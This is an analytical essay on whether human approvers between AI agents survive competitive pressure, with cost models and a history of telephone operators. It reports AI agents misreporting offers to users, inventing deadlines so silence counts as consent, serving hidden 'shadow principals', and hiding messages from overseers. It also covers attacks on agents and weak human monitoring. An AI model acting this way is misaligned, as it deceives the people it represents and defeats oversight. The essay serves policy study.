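# Will competition remove the people placed between AI systems?

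## What it means to place a person between AI systems

Human mediation between AI systems means that a message, order or decision must pass through a person on its way from one AI system to another. Security agencies and AI researchers propose it as a safeguard now that companies are starting to use software to buy, sell and negotiate for them. A person adds time and expense, so a firm that does without one can deal faster and more cheaply. It is unclear whether a requirement for a person can survive this competitive pressure. Much of the evidence comes from older workplaces that put people in the middle of fast traffic, including telephone exchanges, trading floors, railways and cockpits.

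The buyer and seller of a used bicycle might each have an AI agent, and the two agents trade offers until one accepts the other's price. The buyer's agent must then present the deal to the buyer, and it becomes binding only if the buyer consents. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this arrangement in 11,200 runs, using seven bargaining games and eight language models. They simulated the user with another language model, so their results are better evidence of how agents treat a person than of how people behave.

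The buyer sees little of the bargaining. Pan and colleagues let the user chat privately with the user's own agent but not see the channel where the agents bargained, so the user learned about the other side only from the agent. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misreported the talks, claimed an action it had not taken or invented a reason to hurry. The rate ranged from 1.6% for the best of the eight models to 50% for the worst. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52.

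The buyer can refuse, which sends the agents back to bargaining. If they run out of turns, both sides get nothing. The experiment limited turns but did not limit time, so the agents wait until the person responds. Two programs can answer each other in seconds, so a buyer who reads the message after lunch will account for nearly all the time the sale takes.

In *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the AI company Anthropic's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without asking anyone to approve the deals. They closed 186, worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake he would have caught at once if he'd had a veto. But a person who releases contracts can still miss a bad price. In parallel runs, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, yet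 participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Anthropic added in a footnote that it does not think companies should deploy agents this way.

### Agents and the channels between them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running commands, buying or negotiating, with little instruction on each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as running in a loop. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans the next step. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action and returns the result to the model, which plans again. Any pause for human approval is part of that software, so whoever configures the software can remove the pause.

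Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that earlier regulation was based on the assumption that AI affects the world through a human user, who reads the output and decides what to do with it. With an agent, there is no such user unless somebody adds one.

Two agents can communicate through plain-language messages, structured requests between programs, or a file that both of them read and write. Open standards now exist for much of this communication. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools such as databases, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to each other. Google, which pioneered Agent2Agent, has also produced an Agent Payments Protocol, as Computer Weekly reported.

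Different firms' agents have only recently begun to deal with one another, though. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. The exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands subtasks to others. Consumers' own agents, meanwhile, had begun to use companies' services as customers.

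### Relays, approvers and the loop

A human intermediary is a person through whom a message, order or decision must pass to get from one system or party to another. Some intermediaries are relays, who only pass things on, as telephone operators did when they connected calls. An office worker who copies a quotation from a supplier's agent into her own company's agent does the same. Others are approvers, who can stop what passes through, as the bicycle buyer can. A firm can replace a relay with just a working connection, but to replace an approver it needs something that can judge. It may try an automated check, which is software that examines an action before it takes effect and can block it.

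A second distinction is what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for the person to act, so an agent can't buy a bicycle until the person consents. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person intervenes, as when an ordering agent restocks a warehouse while a supervisor watches on a screen and can halt it. IMDA divides human involvement into more levels. At the tightest, the person directs and approves every step. Looser levels require approval only for significant steps, or only for critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions, including any payments, afterwards.

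An approval step can turn into only a chance to object. One agent in Pan and colleagues' experiment told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A user who believed the agent would have thought that staying silent counted as consent.

### Why people want someone in the middle

The plainest reason to place a person between AI systems is to catch errors. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an enforceable travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. The bookings can satisfy every clause and still make a useless trip. A person reading the itinerary would probably notice the mismatch. Errors can also spread from one agent to another. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads other agents down a supply chain to order far too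 much or too little.

Some errors are caused deliberately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments, and no alert goes off because the actions carry a trusted identity. The problem can also arise without a break-in. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) warns that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as its provider or an advertiser, alongside the user it is supposed to represent. The user's own review is one check on that, but a weak one if the agent also writes the summary the user reads.

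Interactions between agents can also run out of control. The five countries' agencies describe a case in which a small flaw makes agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until they exhaust the system's resources. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose a shutdown switch, controlled by a person, for such spirals. But Reid and colleagues note that a failure can spread through linked agents faster than a person can intervene. This is an argument for putting the person in the loop instead of on it. A person with a switch has to notice the problem in time, whereas an action that needs a person's consent can't go ahead until they give it.

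Preventing collusion is a weaker reason to place a person between AI systems. Idowu and colleagues define collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour, such as rival sellers' agents keeping prices high together. In simulated markets, pricing programs have learned to do this without communicating, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. A person relaying messages would have had nothing to intercept in those cases. A person approving prices might have helped, if they knew what a competitive price looked like. For agents that do exchange text, Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary sentences and an overseer could not detect them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, found few proposals for mitigating collusion,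 so its evidence does not yet justify relying on a human reader.

People also want someone to be answerable. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on them. The agent cannot fill that role itself, because dismissal does not deter it and, as Idowu and colleagues observe, a developer can replace a penalised model with a slightly altered copy. One solution is to have a person sign every contract, but a law can instead hold the firm responsible and leave the contracts to the machines.

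Public bodies make most of the concrete proposals. The five countries' guidance calls for a human to sign off high-impact actions. According to CyberScoop, it leaves system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. In August 2026, after an incident it linked to goal misalignment, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. IMDA proposes human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

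These bodies propose placing a person at selected points rather than in every exchange. IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and Idowu and colleagues make the same point about systems with millions of interactions a day. The firm that selects the points also bears the delay when work waits for a person.

### Four outcomes and four kinds of rule

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve large orders between two firms' AI purchasing agents. Competition might lead to abolition, where a firm openly eliminates the approver's job or lawmakers change the rule. It might also lead to bypass, where the job remains but orders move to a channel without the approver. For instance, the firms might split large orders into small ones that fall below the approval threshold.

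It is harder to see from outside when the person's role has become a formality, because they still sign or click but no longer examine anything. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably before, and advises firms to audit their approvals for this reason. Pan and colleagues simulated something close to a formality by having a user answer every consultation with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". Users who participated fully raised their side's payout by 13.7% on average compared with negotiations that had no user. With the stock reply, the gain disappeared (−0.3%), and the agents still misled or pressured their users in 8.6% of games. The payouts measure bargaining rather than how well people catch errors, but they show that a person can be present without improving the result.

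In the remaining outcome, the post survives and involves real work. The approver has the information and time to refuse, and a refusal stops the deal.

Rules that might produce this outcome come in four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What it does | In the bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing rule | A law or contract requires a person to be present | The marketplace must keep a clerk on duty while agents trade |
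| Signature rule | A law gives an act no legal effect unless a person signs or decides | No sale binds until the buyer signs |
| Exclusive-access rule | Only certain people may use a valuable channel | Only licensed brokers may post offers |
| Accountability rule | A named firm or person answers for automated actions, with no person required in each one | The agents close the sale alone and the marketplace's owner pays for errors |

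On paper, these rules have different weaknesses. A clerk can satisfy a staffing rule just by being present. A signature rule gives both parties a motive to obtain the signature, because the contract is worthless without it, but the signer can sign in a second without reading anything. Exclusive access gives the brokers an income to defend and everyone else a reason to build another marketplace. An accountability rule does not keep a person between the systems, and lawmakers may prefer it for that reason if they want someone to blame rather than someone to check what the systems do.

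### How far older trades can serve as evidence

Telephone operators and floor traders worked between people or between firms. No job that places a person between AI systems has yet faced decades of competition, so the historical record covers only part of the question.

Reid and colleagues argue that some practices carry over from human organisations to agents, including audit trails and the separation of duties, under which no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. Other assumptions fail because agents work at machine speed, one flaw can repeat across many identical copies, and messages between agents can drift into forms that people cannot read. A telephone operator could understand a caller, but a person who approves agents' contracts may not understand what the agents have said to each other. The history of telephone operators therefore cannot settle whether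 that person can do the job.

History is better evidence about the parties who have not changed. Firms still pay for the intermediary, rivals still gain by going without, and legislatures still write and repeal the rules. But the gap in speed between a person and an AI agent is wider than the gap between a telephone operator and a mechanical switch, so the pressure to remove the person is greater. If a job disappeared under the weaker pressure, that suggests its modern counterpart will too, while a job's survival is only modest evidence that its counterpart will survive. The person between two AI agents could still be worth more than the operator was, because a caller who reached the wrong number knew it at once, and two agents with a defective contract may not.

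The cases are also not a random sample. Posts that ended in a strike, a statute, a lawsuit or a crash were more likely to leave records than posts that a firm quietly dropped or kept because they were useful. The share of posts that survived in these cases is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often such posts survive in general. A well-documented case can still show how a particular rule failed, and a single post that kept its real work under strong competition is enough to refute the claim that competition always removes the person.

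## The argument that competition removes the person, premise by premise

The argument that competition removes the human intermediary has four premises:

1. The person adds cost and delay, and both grow with traffic.
2. Whoever saves money by removing the person does not bear all the losses that the person prevents.
3. Customers or counterparties can move to a channel without the person.
4. Lawmakers can repeal a rule that requires the person, and firms can avoid the rule or meet it only in form.

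If all four premises hold in some trade, a firm there has a reason to drop its approver, customers may reward it for doing so, and the rule won't stop it. Each premise can hold more in some trades than in others, so the approver's job may survive in one trade but not another. Customers don't strictly need to be free to leave, because a firm without rivals also saves a wage when it removes someone. AT&T replaced most of its telephone operators while facing almost no competition, though it took decades.

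### Cost and delay

Suppose two purchasing agents exchange one message a second, and a person must spend 30 seconds reviewing each message before it goes through. Thirty messages arrive in the time it takes to review one, so the pair needs 30 reviewers. At $60 an hour each, they cost $1,800 an hour. To cover every hour of the week, the firm would need 126 people working 40 hours each.

Even 30 reviewers can keep up only if the messages don't depend on one another. When agents bargain, each offer responds to the previous one, so the agents have to wait for every review. Sixty messages that would have taken a minute then take half an hour, and hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten that. If the messages are independent, the reviewers can work in parallel, but each sees only about a thirtieth of the traffic. One reviewer could approve a flight and another a hotel for the wrong week, without anyone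 noticing the mismatch.

Faster readers would make little difference. Hadfield and Koh note that human communication has an inherent speed limit, while artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly. Software firms already face this problem. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once a coding agent's sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative.

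A person doesn't have to read every message. They can approve the plan at the start or the deal at the end, as the bicycle buyer did, so their work grows with the number of deals rather than the number of messages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that ask a user to approve a plan rather than each step. People may also read plans more carefully than requests for single actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, according to company data reported by the website Hyrax.

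This objection gets a lot right. In the example above, a firm that reviews one deal instead of 60 messages cuts its review bill by a factor of 60. But the bill still grows, because cheap agents make more deals. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use agents for many tasks they would never have attempted themselves. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do, and the agent may not follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. Approving fewer things therefore keeps the person affordable for longer, but the person sees less of what the agent does.

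### Who bears the loss

A purchasing agent that accepts a faulty batch of brake parts may cost its firm a refund but harm drivers far more. If the firm removes the person who would have caught the fault, it saves that person's whole wage but bears only part of the damage.

Law and contracts can make the firm pay for the damage. Two companies whose agents trade with each other can agree in advance who pays for which errors, and a court can order the firm to compensate the drivers. A firm that bore every loss would have no reason to remove a reviewer who was worth the money. In practice, others still bear some of the loss, because victims have to discover the error and trace it to the firm, perhaps years later, and a firm can't pay out more than it has. A company with $10 million in assets bears at most a tenth of a $100 million loss.

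How much this matters depends on what the person costs and how often they catch anything. A firm that cares only about money keeps the person only if

p·q·L·s > w·t + the cost of delay

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the person catches it, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss the firm bears, w the reviewer's wage and t the time a review takes.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that each harmful action causes a loss of $100,000, half of which the firm bears. The firm's expected loss is then $5 per action. A 30-second review at $60 an hour costs $0.50, so before counting delay, the reviewer has to catch more than 10% of the harmful actions to be worth the wage.

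Reviewers do not always meet that threshold. In an Anthropic test that Hyrax describes, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. A review is worth $0.68 to the firm at 13.6%, which is enough to keep the person, but only $0.25 at 5%, which is not. Catch rates vary widely with the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people refused between 33% and 60% of the overreaching actions they saw, which would make a review worth $1.66 to $2.98.

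For society, which bears the whole loss, the break-even catch rate is 5% instead of the firm's 10%. A reviewer who catches 7% is therefore worth the wage to society but not to the firm that pays it. This gap between private and social interest closes if the firm becomes fully liable.

Delay can justify removing even a fairly alert reviewer. At a 13.6% catch rate, keeping the reviewer gains the firm $0.18 per action before counting delay, so the firm should drop the reviewer if a 30-second wait costs more than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Team and Enterprise customers who let an automated check approve actions ship about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may come from the kind of team that adopts the feature, but a firm that attributed even half of it to the feature would easily put the cost of the wait above $0.18.

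The catch rate is also likely to fall as the job goes on. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Their remedies include training, rotating reviewers and adding pauses that make people think. These could raise q, but they cost money too. If a reviewer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the catch rate must exceed 20% to justify the wage.

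Better agents also weaken the case for a reviewer, because they leave less for the reviewer to do. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worth about $0.07 per action, and the firm may be right to remove the person.

### What an automated check leaves over

If the firm runs an automated check first, the person's review adds value only when it catches something the check missed. In the Anthropic test that Hyrax describes, the company's check caught 89% of the dangerous commands. If the person catches 13.6% of the remaining 11%, a review is worth about $0.07.

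| Illustrative case | Share of loss the firm bears | Value of one review to the firm | Wage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, catches 13.6% | Half | $0.68 | $0.50 |
| Person alone, catches 5% | Half | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Person after the check, catches 13.6% of what it missed | Half | $0.07 | $0.50 |
| Person after the check, catches 13.6% of what it missed | All | $0.15 | $0.50 |

In this case, making the firm fully liable does not give it a reason to employ the reviewer. Full liability doubles the value of a review from about $0.07 to $0.15, which is still well below the wage. It also doubles the value of the automated check, from $4.45 per action to $8.90, which gives the firm a strong reason to buy a better one. An accountability rule may therefore lead firms to keep checking actions without keeping a person to do it.

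One of two good replies to this is that errors may be correlated. The calculation assumes that a person catches the same share of the errors the check missed as of all other errors. But automated checks may all miss the same errors, in which case adding more checks helps little and a person who makes different mistakes could help a lot. To earn the $0.50, the reviewer would have to catch 91% of what the check missed with half liability, or 45% with full liability.

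In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), five automated approvers that judged commands from text alone left between 14.8% and 18.8% of tasks harmed, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all. They missed harm that was not visible in the command, such as a routine-looking instruction to run a script that tried to send out the contents of a private settings file. A person who reads the same command cannot see that harm either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an approval prompt for an ordinary setup script, where clicking "yes" authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Shall We Approve?*, an automated approver that also received a report of each command's effects left only 6.7% of tasks harmed.

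So an extra human reviewer helps only if they have information that the check lacks, or can get it. Ringing the supplier to ask whether the order is real, for instance, takes longer than 30 seconds.

The case for keeping the person is stronger when losses are rare but very large. Suppose one action in a million would cause a loss of $100 million. Even after the automated check, a review with a 13.6% catch rate is worth about $1.50 to a firm that bears the whole loss, which is three times the wage cost. It is worth only $0.15 to the company with $10 million in assets. That company would not want to pay for the reviewer, even though society would benefit, unless it had to insure against the full loss.

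But the 13.6% is generous for an event this rare. A full-time reviewer gets through roughly 240,000 actions a year. At these rates, the reviewer would see a catastrophic action that the check had missed about once in 38 years. It's hard to believe anyone would still be looking carefully.

A person makes more sense at a few points where the stakes are high. Suppose a firm sends only its largest payments to a reviewer, who spends ten minutes on each and catches half of the harmful ones that the check missed. If one in 10,000 of these payments is harmful and would cause a $10 million loss, each review costs $10 and is worth $55 to a fully liable firm. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic similarly warns that its check does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The difficulty is choosing which actions to send. As of May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human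 Interaction Problem* found that screening by risk was the only approach that promised both high security and little fatigue, and that no product on the market used it.

### Customers who leave, and customers who pay extra

A firm that keeps its reviewer may lose business to one that does not. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to replace human intermediaries with AI agents because agents can search, compare, negotiate and schedule for much less. They expect this to start where intermediaries are already common, as in estate agency and recruitment. In their forecast, agents first help with single tasks, then take over routine steps while people move to judgement and oversight. Finally, firms rebuild the whole process around agents that deal directly with each other. If this forecast is right, the approver's job will last only through the transition.

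Users may not need to change suppliers to remove the person who approves an AI system's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found 80 in which users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking them. They accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, even though the prompts were meant to protect them.

Other customers may pay to keep a person in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that once machines can produce plausible work at almost no cost, buyers will struggle to tell good work from bad. Sellers who can prove that a person has verified their work can then charge more for it as "human-approved". On this view, a firm that cuts verification to save money gives up its main advantage, especially in finance, healthcare and aviation, where long records of past failures help established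 firms check new work.

This is a serious objection to the idea that customers always choose the cheaper channel. It is a weaker defence of keeping the person, because these customers want assurance, and a firm may be able to supply that another way. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent, which Catalini and colleagues offer as an early example of the market they foresee. The company obtained the insurance by putting the agent through simulated attacks that gave insurers a measure of its risk, without having to promise that a person would approve what the agent said. A "human-approved" label is also easy to earn if the person just clicks to approve, so it protects real work only where buyers can see how carefully the person checks, or where they want a person for their own reasons.

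### How a rule can fail

A legal requirement could keep the person in place even when the firm's calculations and its customers' preferences favor removing them. The premise that such a rule will give way covers three outcomes, in which the rule is repealed, firms bypass it, or the required review becomes a formality. These take different amounts of effort. Repeal usually needs a public decision, which opponents can fight, and a bypass needs another channel. For the review to become a formality, it takes only a tired reviewer and an employer who doesn't mind.

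The best evidence against this premise would be an industry that wants to keep its rule, and Catalini and colleagues explain why one might. They write that firms in finance and healthcare must report errors and can lose their licences over them, so regulation in effect sets a minimum level of verification. They expect such industries to resist full automation longest. Once a firm has built a system of checks that satisfies the regulator, the expense of copying it keeps rivals out, so the firm benefits from the rule.

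An established firm might therefore spend decades lobbying for a checking requirement. But a requirement that software can meet would serve it just as well, and even better if its rivals found that software hard to build. Rules that require a person have a different weakness. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point. A firm can comply by appointing someone and giving them more cases than they can check.

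It is also hard to catch a firm doing this. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe. An inspector can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the reviewer is careless or the agent rarely makes mistakes. To find out, the inspector would have to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

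### Why Catalini, Hui and Wu call the arrangement unstable

The calculations above hold the reviewer's skill and wage fixed. Catalini and colleagues let both change and conclude that keeping a human in the loop is "dynamically unstable", meaning that the arrangement gradually undermines the conditions it depends on.

Their model compares two costs for every task. In its simplest form, the cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the computing power and knowledge available. The cost to verify is

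wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. The paper counts the whole wait as a cost because the person who signed off is answerable until the result is known. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee the result.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker's wage. It has the result verified when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety. This budget corresponds to p·q·L·s in the firm's test. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall into the paper's "safe industrial zone" if verifying them is within budget, and into its "runaway risk zone" if it is not. In the runaway risk zone, firms have a private incentive to deploy agents unchecked.

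More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate but doesn't make human time more plentiful. Unless verification becomes cheaper too, the runaway zone grows. The paper adds that verification may become more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In the model, the stock of experience settles at the amount of practice people get divided by the rate at which they forget. If automation halves the practice, experience eventually halves too, and at the same wage the cost to verify doubles. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop" and, as evidence that it has begun, cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

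Expert reviewers also help to replace themselves, because each correction records their good judgement and a company can use it to train the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The company could try to avoid the problem by having AI verify AI, but they warn that checkers built like the systems they check will make the same errors, so that measured safety improves while actual safety gets worse.

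This account of how the arrangement could fail is persuasive, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The paper assumes that automation reduces human practice and does not estimate how fast. It leaves the codifier's curse out of the core equations to keep the model manageable. The employment figures fit the missing junior loop but don't show that anyone has become worse at catching errors. The model also allows the opposite result, because tools that quickly show an expert what an agent has done would shorten feedback time and make the person cheaper.

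Many of their remedies would change terms in that formula. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise the verification budget. Realistic simulators, like those pilots train on, would replace the lost practice. Monitoring tools and tamper-evident logs would shorten feedback time. They also want agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify their actions, and firms to deploy no more agents than they can check. Governments would pay for independent auditors and for public records of how automated decisions turned out.

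Little of this keeps a person *between* AI systems. The paper recommends a "sandwich", in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people verify and answer for the result. During the machines' part, agents can deal with each other at any speed. The paper even allows that the future may inevitably rely on AI to verify AI, and says that its safety would then depend on the institutions people build now.

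### How much time slow organisations buy

All of this may happen slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention, largely for reasons of safety. A hospital or a bank has contracts, training, insurance and habits based on a person signing, and it can't change them all as soon as a better agent comes out.

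If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the instability that Catalini and colleagues describe could take a generation to play out. That would give regulators time to learn which approvals catch anything, but the people would still be removed eventually. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise those who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed, and they want to redesign bottlenecks where that can be done well. For example, they ask whether drug testing could become faster instead of accepting that trials must take years. The same approach to an approver's queue would be to ask what the approver catches and whether there is a quicker way to catch it.

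The slow-adoption view also fits old organisations better than new software. No union contract protects a coding agent's approval prompt, and the vendor can change the default for everyone at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans. Hyrax reports that Enterprise customers kept the old default unless they chose to switch.

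## Telephone operators: removal without a rival

The American telephone company AT&T removed operators from most calls over about 60 years, while its customers had almost no alternative provider. It dominated the country's telephone service for about a century through regional subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System. No law required it to employ operators, and after a 1913 settlement with the Department of Justice effectively made it a regulated monopoly, it had few rivals that could have forced it to remove them. The case therefore tests whether the argument needs its third premise, that customers can leave.

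AT&T had kept its operators in the earlier years when it faced real competition. Its original patents expired in 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the market. By 1907 they had about half of it, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). The independents advertised automatic switching as cheaper, more private and free of operators' mistakes, while AT&T advertised the service its operators gave. AT&T began to convert to automatic switching only once the independents were in decline.

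### What an operator did

When a customer picked up the telephone to make a call, a light came on at a switchboard in the local exchange, and an "A" operator asked for the number. On some boards she could plug in the connection herself. More often she passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit, sometimes with a third operator linking the two exchanges. The "A" operator then monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

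Operators worked mostly as relays, but they did more than connect calls. Price describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 customers by name, looked for people around town when they didn't answer, took messages and called the police in an emergency. Other operators looked up numbers or helped callers whose connections had failed.

The rest of the company had developed around the operator's job. Telephones had no dials because callers spoke to an operator. Directories listed an exchange name and four digits, which suited spoken requests. The accounts depended on the operators' tickets, and regulators approved rates that reflected the operators' wages.

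### Why growth made the operator expensive

A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, since each subscriber can call every other. A town with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000, and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. A caller might ask for any of them, so city operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard and learn more exchange names, and more operators handled each call.

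Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to N². If a possible connection costs c with operators and c′ with machines, and converting the exchange costs F, then conversion pays when

(c − c′) · N²/2 > F

Converting a city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much. For conversion to pay in a town half the size, either F must fall to a quarter of its value or the saving per connection must quadruple.

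The square probably overstates how quickly labour costs rose. In census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce, the telephone industry employed 12.7 people per million calls in both 1907 and 1922, although the number of telephones more than doubled between those years. Those figures combine cities with small towns and operators with linemen and clerks, so the cost per call could still have risen in the cities. But even if it stayed flat, AT&T had a problem because the number of calls had also more than doubled, to 24.6 billion a year. AT&T warned in a 1930 memorandum that if growth continued, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

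### From 1889 to 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. According to industry lore, the local operator was married to a competing undertaker and sent her husband the calls meant for Strowger. Whether or not the story is true, it suggests a reason to remove operators that is unrelated to wages, since a person who connects calls can also misdirect them.

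Strowger's company opened its first commercial exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. It offered the system to the Bell companies, which did not reply. By 1910 only about 300,000 subscribers in the country, a few per cent of the total, could dial their own calls, and they were customers of the independent telephone companies. The machines were useful to small exchanges, which struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock.

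AT&T's own early trials produced no real savings and no better service. Its engineers inspected independents' automatic exchanges in 1904, and the company later acquired some independents that had them. Rivals kept the technology in use for 25 years and gave AT&T working examples to study, though they did not force AT&T to adopt it.

In 1917 AT&T's engineers advised the subsidiaries to convert large cities with several exchanges to dial service. They expected this to reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, though Price dates the first fully automated Bell office to December 1921. Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last conversion came on 4 June 1978 on Santa Catalina, a Californian island with about 2,000 residents.

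### Why it took so long

For the first 30 years, part of the trouble was that the machine could not match operators on speed and errors, which it did only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the other part was that so many activities depended on the operator. For example, callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they could not dial with only ten digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name. It also had to hand out new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, find other ways to monitor calls and teach the public to dial. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, though switching it over took only minutes.

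Their model shows how such dependence can block a machine that saves money on its own task. Each activity, such as billing, has a basic cost of 1. Automating call switching lowers that cost by α/2, and automating the activity's own task lowers it by another α/2. The cost is also lower by β whenever the two match, meaning that both are manual or both automatic. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, figures chosen only for illustration, the results are:

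| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Call switching only | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.65 |

Replacing only the operators makes the firm worse off, because it saves 0.10 and loses 0.15. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2. A fully automated system would be much cheaper to run, but the firm must first pay to convert every activity, so it waits until the machines improve or the market grows.

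The model proves that this trap is possible, but it doesn't prove that AT&T was in it. Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure β. Their evidence is AT&T's records of what it had to change, and census data showing that telephone companies took on more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers in cities that converted. This evidence makes a good case that the operator was hard to separate from the rest of the business, but it doesn't show how many of the 30 years that difficulty accounts for.

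The evidence on the next 60 years is better. Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and an AT&T list of 164 larger cities to find out when each city converted to dial service. They identified 688 cities that had converted at least partly by April 1940 and matched them to census records. City size mattered far more than anything else they tested. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Dial service was profitable mainly in cities, and 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so it was far from reaching the whole country.

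Price gives more weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War and led AT&T's managers to reconsider automation. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities with tighter labour markets for young women converted sooner. But their test compares cities, so it would miss the effect of a nationwide rise in wages. Wages may well explain why AT&T began converting when it did, and city size may well explain the order in which it converted cities.

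### Did monopoly cause the delay?

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that limiting a monopoly's return on capital through price regulation favours machines over workers, even though it might seem to give the company little reason to save money. A company that may earn a certain return on its capital has a reason to own more of it, and AT&T used the cost of dial equipment to justify higher rates. Because its margin was fixed, AT&T could increase profits mainly by serving more customers, and its reliance on switchboard operators held back that growth. This is also the best explanation of why AT&T replaced them without pressure from a rival.

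They are less sure how competition would have affected the pace of conversion. A rival might have pushed AT&T to convert sooner, but it would also have taken some of AT&T's customers, leaving fewer calls over which to spread the cost of the equipment. They cite a study which found that cement plants facing more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

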